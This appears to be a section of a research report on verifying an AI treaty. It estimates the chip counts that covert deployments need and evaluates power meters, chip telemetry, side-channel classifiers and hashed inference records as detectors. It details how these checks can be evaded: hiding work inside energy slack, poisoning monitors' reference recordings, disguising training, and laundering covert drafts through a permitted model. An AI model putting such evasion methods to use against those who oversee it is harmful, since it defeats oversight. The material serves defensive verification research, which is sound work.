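Prices give a crude upper bound on the number of chips needed. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote on open mathematical problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's rates. If the work took a week and the whole sum went to H100s at $31,000 each, written off over four years, it would cover about 100,000 H100s for that week. At the speed GB300s reach with DeepSeek-R1, about 140 of them could have produced the same number of tokens in a week.

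The true number is probably far below 100,000, because OpenAI's prices also cover electricity, staff, research and profit. If a tenth of the price went to chips, the number would be 10,000 H100s, though the new model may have cost more to run than Astra. So the claim that hundreds of chips suffice is well supported for models like DeepSeek-R1, but much less certain for the most capable models, which matter most for a treaty.

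### What different uses would need

The table shows the formula's results for four kinds of use, at 50 tokens a second per agent. The last column is for a model that would take ten times as much compute to run as DeepSeek-R1.

| Use | Assumed scale | GB300 chips, model like DeepSeek-R1 | GB300 chips, model ten times as costly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propaganda posts | 1 billion tokens a day | 3 | 32 |
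| Persuasive conversations | 10 million people a day, 5,000 tokens each | 160 | 1,600 |
| Break-ins | 3,000 agents | 42 | 420 |
| Weapons design | 100 agents | 1 | 14 |
| Automated research | 10,000 agents | 140 | 1,400 |
| Automated research, larger | 30,000 agents | 420 | 4,200 |

The scale of about 10,000 agents comes from a reported case, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The other scales are guesses chosen to show the order of magnitude.

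The figures for propaganda are low because generating text takes little compute. Even the 10 million daily conversations would need only about 80 GB300s at the slower server setting, which writes 12.5 tokens a second, still faster than most people read. An evening peak might double or triple that number of chips. A propaganda operation is more likely to run short of convincing accounts and people willing to listen than of chips.

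For break-ins, the table assumes 100 agents for each of about 30 targets, the number targeted in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. An attacker who searched many companies' software for unknown vulnerabilities could use far more agents, and one with a few well-chosen targets could manage with far fewer.

The number of chips needed is hardest to estimate for weapons design. A small team of specialists might need only a few copies of a very capable model, so the number of chips would depend on the memory needed to hold the model. MLPerf includes a DeepSeek-R1 result from a single server with eight B200 chips, and a server of that kind would be enough for the 100 agents. The team would probably spend more time on laboratory work, materials and physical simulations than on querying the model. Accounting for AI chips would do very little against this use.

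Automated AI research needs the most computation, because the agents must run experiments to test their ideas. If 10,000 agents each kept an average of one chip busy with experiments, the experiments would occupy 10,000 chips, about 70 times as many as the agents would need to write their text. One chip per agent is a guess, but it suggests that covert AI research would be easier to notice than the other uses. Many of the experiments might be lawful individually, because the MIRI draft requires approval only for training above 10²² FLOP, which would keep one H100 busy at full speed for about two months. A state could run thousands of smaller experiments without breaking that rule.

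How much a covert deployment achieves also depends on what AI rivals have. If rivals lawfully ran millions of copies of a slightly weaker model, 10,000 covert copies would add little, and the state would need far more to gain an advantage. If the covert model could do things that no permitted model could, a few racks might be enough. A small deployment is most dangerous when the gap in ability is large, which is also when its effects are most likely to stand out.

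Nearly every row in the table lists fewer chips than the thousands that Baker and colleagues call large-scale. A deployment above that limit could do a very large amount of work, since 5,000 GB300s could run about 360,000 copies of DeepSeek-R1 at 50 tokens a second each. The limit makes sense for training and mass commercial use, but it would be too high for a treaty meant to prevent espionage or weapons design.

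### The installed stock

These deployments need only a tiny fraction of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI counts the world's supply in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. It notes that the conversion is most accurate for training, because inference often depends more on memory speed.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 25 percent of the world total. Almost 4 million of those came from Google's own TPU chips. It also estimates that Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips, and that the five largest US owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

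The table compares two possible footprints with these holdings. The smaller is the benchmark's 900 H200s, which count as 900 H100-equivalents, and the larger is ten times that.

| Stock at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share used by 900 | Share used by 9,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World | about 20 million | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| Google | about 5 million | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Chinese companies | about 1.1 million | 0.08% | 0.8% |
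| Smuggled into China (median estimate) | 660,000 | 0.14% | 1.4% |

A 1 percent error in Google's accounts would cover 50,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times the larger footprint. But the largest US fleets belong to private companies, so a government would have to involve or deceive a company's staff to hide work in one.

The owner of a chip often does not use it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing, and it attributes rented chips to the cloud company. A verifier could use a register of owners to find which company to ask about a chip, but that company might know only which customer had rented it.

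Public estimates are also much too coarse to reveal a covert deployment. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an inconsistency that had inflated its estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, according to its *Changelog*. That is enough for about 1,100 deployments of 900 chips. The correction gives no reason to doubt the broad picture of who owns how many chips, but a treaty's register would have to list individual chips rather than estimate totals from company revenue.

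The stock has grown quickly since those estimates. Epoch AI found that it tripled in 2025, which means companies added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times those of 2025, the stock would pass 50 million by the end of that year, and 900 H100-equivalents would be less than 0.002 percent of it.

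Chips are also getting better at running agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A verifier who tracked only H100-equivalents would therefore underestimate how many agents a given share of the chip stock could run.

### Smuggled chips

Chips that already move through informal channels may be the easiest to leave out of a declaration. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have met some of the demand there.

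The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, made an early estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 and a 90 percent range from 20,000 to 800,000. As one check, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who gave their stock had on average about 1,200 chips per listing for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. That implied a total of roughly 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

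Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers smuggling through the end of 2025 and combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and news reports, which allege about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowers this total for allegations that may be false, then raises it for undiscovered cases. It assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

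The second method multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the amount each sells in a year, and gives 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Most of the increase over CNAS's figure comes from adding 2025 and counting in H100-equivalents. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 chips, well within CNAS's range. Later trade data also fits large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

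None of this shows that anyone runs a covert model on smuggled chips. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and the buyers include ordinary companies. The owners could register their chips under a treaty amnesty, although they might fear that the United States would use the register to trace the smugglers.

The size of each order matters more here than the total. In New York Times reporting cited by Epoch AI, one seller said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. An order of 300 modern chips could run 20,000 copies of a model like DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI also counts an order of 2,400 chips, placed through a broker, that was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by NVIDIA.

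Even a large discrepancy in chip counts can stay unresolved. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, while NVIDIA had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model is also consistent with none having gone there.

A search for hidden chips would therefore have to be extremely thorough to rule out small deployments. If inspectors found 95 percent of the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate, the remaining 33,000 H100-equivalents could still support 36 deployments of 900 chips, or three of 9,000. The same search would rule out running a 100,000-H100 deployment on smuggled chips.

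## Whether power meters and chip telemetry can find undeclared work

A search for hidden chips would probably miss deployments of a few hundred chips, and an operator could also run undeclared work on chips it has declared. In that case, the verifier would have to check the operator's account of those chips against something the operator does not control. Electricity use is the obvious candidate, because chips cannot compute without power.

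In 2026, researchers tested readings from external sensors and telemetry from the chip itself. External sensors, such as a power meter or a probe clamped around a supply cable, sit outside the chip, where the verifier can guard them. Telemetry is the chip's own readings, such as its temperature, its power draw and how busy it is. It costs almost nothing to collect, but it reaches the verifier through software that the operator controls. Baker and colleagues would use external sensors for compute accounting, but they list building suitable sensors and predicting how much power a given workload should draw as unsolved problems.

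### How much hidden work a power total allows

Every operation uses energy, so the energy a chip used over a month limits how much work it could have done. The limit is loose because the energy per operation varies. If inspectors check only energy use, an operator can do the declared work with less energy than they allow for and spend the rest on undeclared work. More declared work gives the operator more energy to save, but leaves less chip time for undeclared work.

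Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, put both effects into a formula for a single chip:

β(h) = min[s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ]

β is the largest amount of hidden work that the power total cannot rule out. It is a share of what the chip could do if it ran declared work at full speed the whole time. Utilization, h, is the share of that capacity which the declared work occupies. The expression s·h + b is the limit set by energy, and (1 − h)·γ is the limit set by time. The smaller of the two applies. The other letters stand for properties of the chip:

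- s is the hidden work that the operator could power with energy saved on the declared work.
- b is the hidden work it could power with energy saved on overhead, which is what the chip draws for leakage, cooling and the like.
- γ is the speed of the hidden work relative to the declared work.

They measured an NVIDIA A100, an older data-center chip. Its declared work used 16-bit numbers and cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on which numbers the chip multiplied. Hidden work in a cheaper 8-bit format cost as little as 0.51. The overhead ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold chip to 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. Allowing for a 5 percent meter error at each end widens the gap from 33.3 to 41.2 watts. At its published top speed, the chip does 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format and 624 trillion in the 8-bit one. That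 gives:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

γ = 624 / 312 = 2

Suppose the chip runs at 42 percent utilization for one second and does 131 trillion declared operations. An honest operator might use anywhere from 144 to 287 joules for them, and the energy used for overhead is uncertain by another 41 joules. An operator at the low end of both ranges could use the remaining 184 joules for about 361 trillion hidden operations, 1.16 times what the chip could do in a full second of declared work. The chip has time for them because the declared work leaves 0.58 seconds free and the hidden operations, which are 8-bit, run twice as fast.

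| Utilization (h) | Hidden work that energy allows | Hidden work that time allows | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

Up to 42 percent utilization, more declared work makes undeclared work easier to hide. Beyond that point, more declared work leaves less room for undeclared work, and a completely full chip has none. The top row describes a chip that is on but idle. A verifier would therefore prefer declared chips to be either nearly full or switched off.

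Inference rarely fills a chip in this sense. Customers send fewer requests at night, and a chip that writes text spends much of its time waiting for memory, so it may use only a small part of its arithmetic capacity even when it looks busy. Kimpson and colleagues ran a test program limited by arithmetic, and they expect the energy per operation to vary much more for work limited by memory. The peak of 1.16 may therefore be too low for a data center that mostly answers questions. However, a covert model would also compete with the permitted work for memory access, which the formula leaves out.

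The formula also assumes that the declared work actually ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. The result therefore applies only to undeclared work, not to misdeclared work.

The 1.16 figure is an upper bound that an operator might not be able to reach. It assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead all use as little energy as possible at the same time. It also uses published top speeds, and with the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the bound would be 0.91. To test how much an operator could hide, they built pairs of runs on a second A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work and used the same total energy, but one also did hidden work. The hidden work was equal to as much as 0.41 of the chip's capacity, at a utilization of about 22 percent. A verifier with only the power total would have accepted every one of those runs. The true worst case for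 this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure is large.

### Tightening the limit

A verifier who knows more than the total power can lower β. The table lists the conditions Kimpson and colleagues added, and each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Condition | Worst-case β |
| --- | --- |
| The verifier confirms the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The verifier reruns the declared work on its own chips and knows the operator's clock speed | 0.34 |
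| Hidden work costs as much energy per operation as a real language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip already in use | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work removes most of the doubt about how much energy it uses, provided that the verifier's chips behave like the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues allowed for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, a few percent. Three more A100s were within 2 or 3 percent of the first, but chips from different manufacturers might differ by more. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54 at this step instead of 0.34.

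The clock speed is a bigger obstacle. Chips raise their voltage when they run faster, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, by the paper's estimate. A verifier who does not know the operator's clock speed gains almost nothing from rerunning the work, and β stays near 1. An antenna might read the clock speed from outside, or the operator might agree to lock it, but Kimpson and colleagues say no method is ready to deploy. Every figure below 1.16 in the table depends on solving this problem.

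The condition on hidden work rules out an unrealistic case, since the 0.51 picojoules come from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. For a more realistic case, Kimpson and colleagues ran real text through one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, in mostly 8-bit arithmetic and measured at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the same spare energy can power about a fifth as much hidden work. The condition suits the search for a covert language model fairly well, since such a model would run layers of this kind. But Kimpson and colleagues measured only two configurations of one layer from one small model, and they do not claim that all useful work takes as much energy.

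They also calculated β for hidden work in the 16-bit format only and got 0.66 without any reruns. They justify that restriction by arguing that nobody could train a frontier model in 8-bit arithmetic. The restriction would not help against covert inference, because operators can run a finished model in 8-bit or smaller numbers.

Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from overhead. If the verifier could measure the overhead with a trusted on-site instrument, β would fall to 0.030.

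A β of 0.059 across 100,000 chips would leave room for about 5,900 chips' worth of hidden work. This extrapolates from one chip, and Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for a whole facility. In a facility, the operator chooses how to spread declared work across the chips, and the meter also measures power used for cooling and power conversion. If β did hold at that scale, the hidden work could be more than six times the 900 H200s in the earlier benchmark example. Even a β of 0.030 would leave room for 3,000 chips' worth. Power totals could therefore help expose a very large covert deployment, but they could not rule out the small ones that seem sufficient for espionage or propaganda.

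### Comparing a chip with a recording of its lawful work

Kimpson tested a check in which the verifier records the current a chip draws during its declared work, then monitors the chip and raises an alarm when the current stops resembling this reference recording. The check does not involve counting operations.

Kimpson clamped a probe around the supply cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. All the AI jobs used a small model with 168 million weights. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, writing text and sitting idle. He trained a statistical model on five-second stretches of this work, then used separate recordings of lawful work to set the threshold for calling a stretch unusual. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches were unusual.

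He then hid training episodes of between 5 and 240 seconds inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he could score, half of them within three seconds. In separate tests on individual time windows, covering several kinds of disguised training, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows in every group.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but 8.35 of those hours were idle time and only 28 minutes were inference. It raised no alarms during inference, though a sample that short is also consistent with about six false alarms an hour. Even at the observed rate of one every 8.8 hours per chip, 100,000 chips would send the verifier about 11,000 false alarms an hour, and the base-rate problem would return.

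The check depends on the quality of its reference. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. A loud failure happens when inspectors forget to record some kind of lawful work, so the monitor raises alarms whenever the chip does it. When idle time was missing from the reference, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time. These false alarms are a nuisance, but the verifier at least knows something is wrong.

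A failure that raises no extra alarms is more dangerous. If the operator runs training while inspectors record the reference, the monitor may accept training as lawful. A small amount of training in the recordings cut the detection rate for one disguised run from 100 percent to zero, with no extra alarms on lawful work. An innocent mistake can have the same result. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings that define normal work but kept it in those that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on lawful work.

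A verifier can test for this by running some training openly and checking that the monitor flags it. The monitor with the idle-time mistake flagged 0.17 percent of such training, while the working one flagged all of it. But open training does not expose every fault. When the reference included a little training, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training but missed the disguised run altogether. The test work therefore has to resemble the hidden work the verifier is worried about.

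Kimpson also advises inspectors to supervise the recording and spread it over several days. In one trial, a test using a reference recorded within about four minutes flagged 29 percent of the same lawful work on other days. Baker and colleagues suggest making the recordings on the verifier's own chips to keep the operator away from the recordings. These would then have to closely match recordings from the operator's chips, and Kimpson's test on a single chip doesn't show whether they would.

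Outside the laboratory, the reference would also have to cover many more kinds of work. A cloud company may run dozens of models for thousands of customers, and each new kind of work would need recording before the monitor could accept it. Kimpson did not test how cost or accuracy would change as the reference grew.

### Detecting training

Other studies use labeled examples to train a classifier, a program that tells training, inference and non-AI work apart. The largest is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They ran 162 different jobs on nine types of NVIDIA chip, about 117 chip-hours in all, and read nine telemetry values once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The values did not include any of the data on the chip, so a verifier could collect them without reading customers' requests or a company's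 weights.

The classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training in 98.2 percent of cases. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of non-training cases. Simpler tests do much worse. On one chip type, a test based only on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic would place 35 percent of the non-training jobs examined within the range of training.

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97 percent of the alarms were correct, but more than 60 percent of their runs were training. In a data center that does mostly lawful inference, a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent would make most alarms false, as in the earlier example of a million chips.

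Disguised training was harder to catch. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, each time leaving the tested family out of the classifier's examples. Detection averaged 92 percent. It was at least 99.6 percent for training spread over several chips in one machine, but 43 to 87 percent for disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier caught every case of a disguise once it had examples of it, so a verifier would benefit from keeping the current version secret and updating it often.

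These results hold only if the operator cannot falsify the telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari call for a protected way to read the values, a signature on each report and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues note that the tamper-resistant parts do not exist yet. Wall power offers a partial check. In 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's power reading with a smart plug's. Across the ordinary jobs, each extra watt reported by the chip corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. Some disguised runs made the rest of the computer use more power, which only the plug measured.

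An external probe avoids the problem of falsified telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one to the power cable of an H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. Once they had given it examples of other disguises, it caught at least 99 percent of the training hidden by three of four disguises. It caught 48 to 88 percent of the training hidden by the fourth, and an additional test raised that to at least 98 percent.

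Classifiers do not always work on recordings from another laboratory, though. Kimpson fitted two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their recordings and tested both versions on his own. One labeled all of his lawful prompt reading as training, and the other missed one of his disguised runs completely. He could not quite reproduce their accuracy on their own data, so part of the disagreement may come from his equipment or methods.

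A meter for a whole building is easier to install than a probe on every chip, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes how the meter's readings could reveal training. In synchronous training, the chips compute hard, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Inference has no such rhythm, because servers keep adding new requests and dropping finished ones. In simulations, the method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Against the most effective disguise, it caught at least 87 percent of runs over a day, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. The study used no measurements from a real data center, and other machinery with a similar rhythm also triggers the alarm.

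Power meters and chip telemetry make it risky for a state to train a covert model on declared chips, but a state that already has the model only needs to run inference.

### Identifying a model

A tax authority's chatbot and a covert model that writes intrusion software both run inference. A training detector that correctly labels both as inference does not help the verifier tell which one is covert.

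The designers of these detectors also try to make them insensitive to differences between models. Gargiulo and Kulp tested theirs on models it had not seen before and counted it a success when its answers stayed the same. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power and memory use, partly so that it does not depend on the particular models in its examples. Those levels might have helped to identify a model.

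Kimpson's monitor is closer to what a verifier would need, because it flags anything unlike the declared work. Some evidence suggests it can detect differences within inference. When he left prompt reading out of the reference data, the monitor flagged all the prompt reading, although the same model did both the reading and the writing. Prompt reading is limited by arithmetic speed and text writing by memory bandwidth, so they put different loads on the chip. The loads from two models that both write text would probably differ much less.

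He did not test that case, because all the lawful work came from one model and none of the hidden work was inference by another. Even for the work he did test, the scores overlapped slightly. Stretches of lawful work scored 0.39 to 0.68 on the monitor's scale of unusualness, while training and non-AI work scored 0.66 to 0.71. An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip's activity did not match the declaration. The cause might be training, a scientific simulation or an error in the declaration.

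Security researchers studying how to steal secrets have shown that models can leave recognizable traces during inference. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) ran eight public language models from four families on an NVIDIA A40 chip and recorded its power and temperature for two minutes at a time. A program trained on these recordings identified the right family in 95 percent of cases. It also worked out features of a model's design, such as its number of layers. When other processes were running on the chip, accuracy stayed above 89 percent.

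The test conditions were favorable because the researchers let the chip cool to 28°C before each recording, the largest models had about 3 billion weights, and the program chose among model families it already knew. A verifier would have no recordings of a covert model and could only check whether a chip's readings fit the declared model, as Kimpson's monitor does.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes another attack of this kind, called Veiled Pathways. An attacker who rented part of a chip used telemetry on the traffic between the chip and the rest of the computer to identify which language model a neighbor was running on another part. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for oversight rather than for attack. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it reads 24 detailed counters inside the chip and distinguishes families of inference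 work with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but reading the counters increases the running time by 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. That might be tolerable for a short spot check, but not for continuous monitoring of a data center that serves customers.

| Study | Source of the readings | What the method tells apart | Tested on inference by different models? |
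| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Telemetry | Training and everything else | Only to check that it treats them alike |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe | Training, inference and non-AI work | Only to check that it treats them alike |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Simulated building meter | Synchronous training and inference | No |
| Kimpson | Current probe | Declared and undeclared work | No |
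| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Telemetry | Four known model families | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Counters inside the chip | Families of inference work | Yes |

The same readings can also expose secrets that an operator has a right to keep. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, the company replied that operators should turn telemetry off for sensitive uses such as Confidential Computing. A treaty might rely on both Confidential Computing to protect the operator's models and telemetry to check what the chips do. Its designers would have to ensure that only the verifier receives the readings.

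Better sensors might not distinguish two models with the same design. Suppose an operator trains a permitted model further until it has forbidden abilities. The covert copy has the same number of layers and weights, so it carries out almost the same operations in the same order, with different numbers. Kimpson and colleagues found that changing only the numbers varied the energy per operation by a factor of up to 1.88, but that was between artificial extremes, such as multiplying only zeros. Two versions of the same model would probably differ far less, and nobody has measured whether a probe could detect the difference among thousands of mixed requests. The versions might still answer the same question differently, so a verifier would need to examine their answers to tell them apart.

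## Whether records of inference can prove which model ran

A verifier can check an answer that the operator attributes to a permitted model by running that model again on the same question. If a covert model wrote the recorded answer, the two answers should not match.

### How the check works

The operator must not be able to change its records afterwards, so the verifier first collects hashes of the messages, which would no longer match if the text changed. The check then has five steps:

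1. A device at the edge of the data center calculates hashes of everything that passes and sends them to the verifier with the time. The operator keeps the messages.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator takes the prompts and answers behind those hashes to a cluster that both sides guard, and declares which model wrote the answers.
4. The cluster runs the declared model on the prompts, rebuilds the messages and hashes them.
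5. If the new hashes match the old ones, the records pass.

In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token. Two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the longer answer and the first 30 tokens of the shorter one, so an operator challenged on that hash has to supply both prompts.

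The operator has no practical way to invent a harmless message with the same hash as a covert model's message, so it has to hand over the real text and can lie only about which model wrote it. The verifier also has to choose records at random, because an operator who could predict the choice would put the covert work in the other records. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that nobody can predict which records will be picked. It describes a similar check, designed to stop thieves from smuggling a company's model out through its own service.

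Language models pick each word partly at random, so a permitted model could in principle produce nearly any sentence, and rerunning it without controlling that randomness would prove little. Rinberg and colleagues therefore log the seed, a number from which a fixed rule derives every random choice in an answer. With the seed fixed, the output of an honestly run model is almost fully determined. The researchers also point out that an operator can defeat methods that compare only a model's internal values by running the permitted model over any text afterwards and recording values that match.

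Recomputation does not catch an operator that has a permitted model rewrite a covert model's drafts, because the permitted model did write the final text. The draft would have to appear in the prompt, however, and the device at the edge also hashes incoming prompts. A prompt with no incoming hash must have come from inside the building, but this is not a useful clue because lawful agents also generate many of their own prompts there. A draft sent from a hidden site and disguised as a customer's request would have an ordinary incoming hash.

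### Recording the traffic

The gateway proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would sit just inside the point where the data center decrypts internet traffic. It contains no processor that both sides have to trust. The verifier relies on the part that calculates the hashes, and a passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal going to the verifier. The operator can recalculate every hash and confirm that nothing else is leaving. To generate random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

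The storage estimate assumes 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, with each token sent in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting. In a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes of hashes, and the operator would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of messages. At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the verifier's storage would cost about €3.6 million. The operator's would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

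These figures are deliberately high. If the operator kept only the tokens, at four bytes each, and rebuilt the formatting when challenged, it would need about 25 petabytes. Putting more tokens under each hash would also protect customers. With one token per hash, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and match the results to the records to read an answer word by word. The paper recommends at least ten tokens per packet, or a hash that covers many packets.

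Nobody has built the gateway yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits. But other groups have built the hardest parts at full speed, and stock exchanges already use similar taps to watch traders. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

The design covers only data that crosses the boundary through the gateway. It depends on separate physical monitoring to rule out radio signals and other ways for data to leave the building, and it leaves the recomputation to other researchers.

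A record of data leaving the building also does not show covert work done inside it, only the results sent out. If a covert model spent three months on weapons research, its operator might need only a few pages of conclusions, which an engineer could carry out on paper. Random sampling would never find this work, because it left no record to sample. The paper suggests also checking how busy the chips were and tapping the cables between them. Power readings would help show how busy the chips were, but small deployments could still go undetected.

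### How many records to check

The arithmetic is the same as for inspectors looking for missing chips. If a share p of the records is false, k independent random checks all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0.1 percent and the verifier makes 3,200 checks, the chance of missing everything is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 percent, so the verifier has about a 96 percent chance of catching the operator. The formula does not include the total number of records, for the same reason that a poll of 3,200 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

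But the formula assumes that p stays the same, while a covert deployment of a fixed size makes up a smaller share of the records as lawful traffic grows. The table uses the earlier example of a propaganda operation that produces a billion tokens a day, and assumes that covert and lawful records are equally long.

| Lawful tokens a day | Covert share (p) | Checks for a 96% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
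| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 3,200 |
| 10 trillion | 0.01% | 32,000 |
| 46 trillion (Google's interfaces) | 0.002% | 147,000 |
| 140 trillion (China, March 2026) | 0.0007% | 448,000 |

A verifier who kept to 3,200 checks would have only a 2 percent chance of finding the operation in China's traffic.

The extra checks need little compute relative to an operation of this size. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses an average record of 6,000 tokens, most of them in the prompt, and a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Recomputing 3,200 such records takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or half an hour on one chip that does 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At a tenth of that speed, 448,000 checks a day would occupy about 30 chips.

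The fewer records a covert model leaves, the larger the share of records the verifier must check. The propaganda operation would leave about 167,000 a day, so the verifier would have to check roughly one record in 52,000, whatever the size of the background. If a weapons team sent out only 100 answers a day, the verifier would have to check one record in 31. For China's traffic, that would occupy about 50,000 chips running at a tenth of full speed, or about 1,700 if the verifier could wait a month to reach the same confidence. Sampling is therefore good at finding covert models that serve many people but poor at quickly finding ones that serve a few.

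### Why honest answers differ

The comparison is difficult because a model often gives different answers to the same prompt and seed. Computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.

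An AI chip adds many numbers at once by splitting each sum into parts. The split depends on the type of chip, the software, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together. Different splits cause tiny differences in rounding, which can change the model's choice when two words are almost equally likely. The rest of the answer may then differ too. Rinberg and colleagues found that for about 2 percent of tokens, the choice was close enough for rounding to decide it.

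The verifier therefore feeds the model the prompt and the recorded answer together, instead of having it write the answer again. In a single pass, the model shows which word it would have chosen at each position. A changed word doesn't affect the comparison of the words after it. Reading text this way is also typically 3 to 10 times as fast as writing it. Each recorded word gets a score for how plausibly an honest run with that seed could have chosen it, given normal rounding.

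Karvonen and other members of the same group developed this kind of scoring in *DiFR* (2025), which tests whether the operator ran the declared model with the declared settings, so that rounding explains any differences, or used other weights, a less precise number format or different settings. Rinberg and colleagues report that, within 300 tokens, the method ranked a copy of a model stored in low-precision 4-bit numbers as more suspicious than the honest copy over 99.9 percent of the time. A version that also compares compressed internal values needed as few as two tokens.

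An unrelated covert model should be easier to catch than a 4-bit copy of the permitted model, because the copy behaves much like the original. A permitted model with secret extra training could be harder to catch, depending on how much the training changed its answers to ordinary requests.

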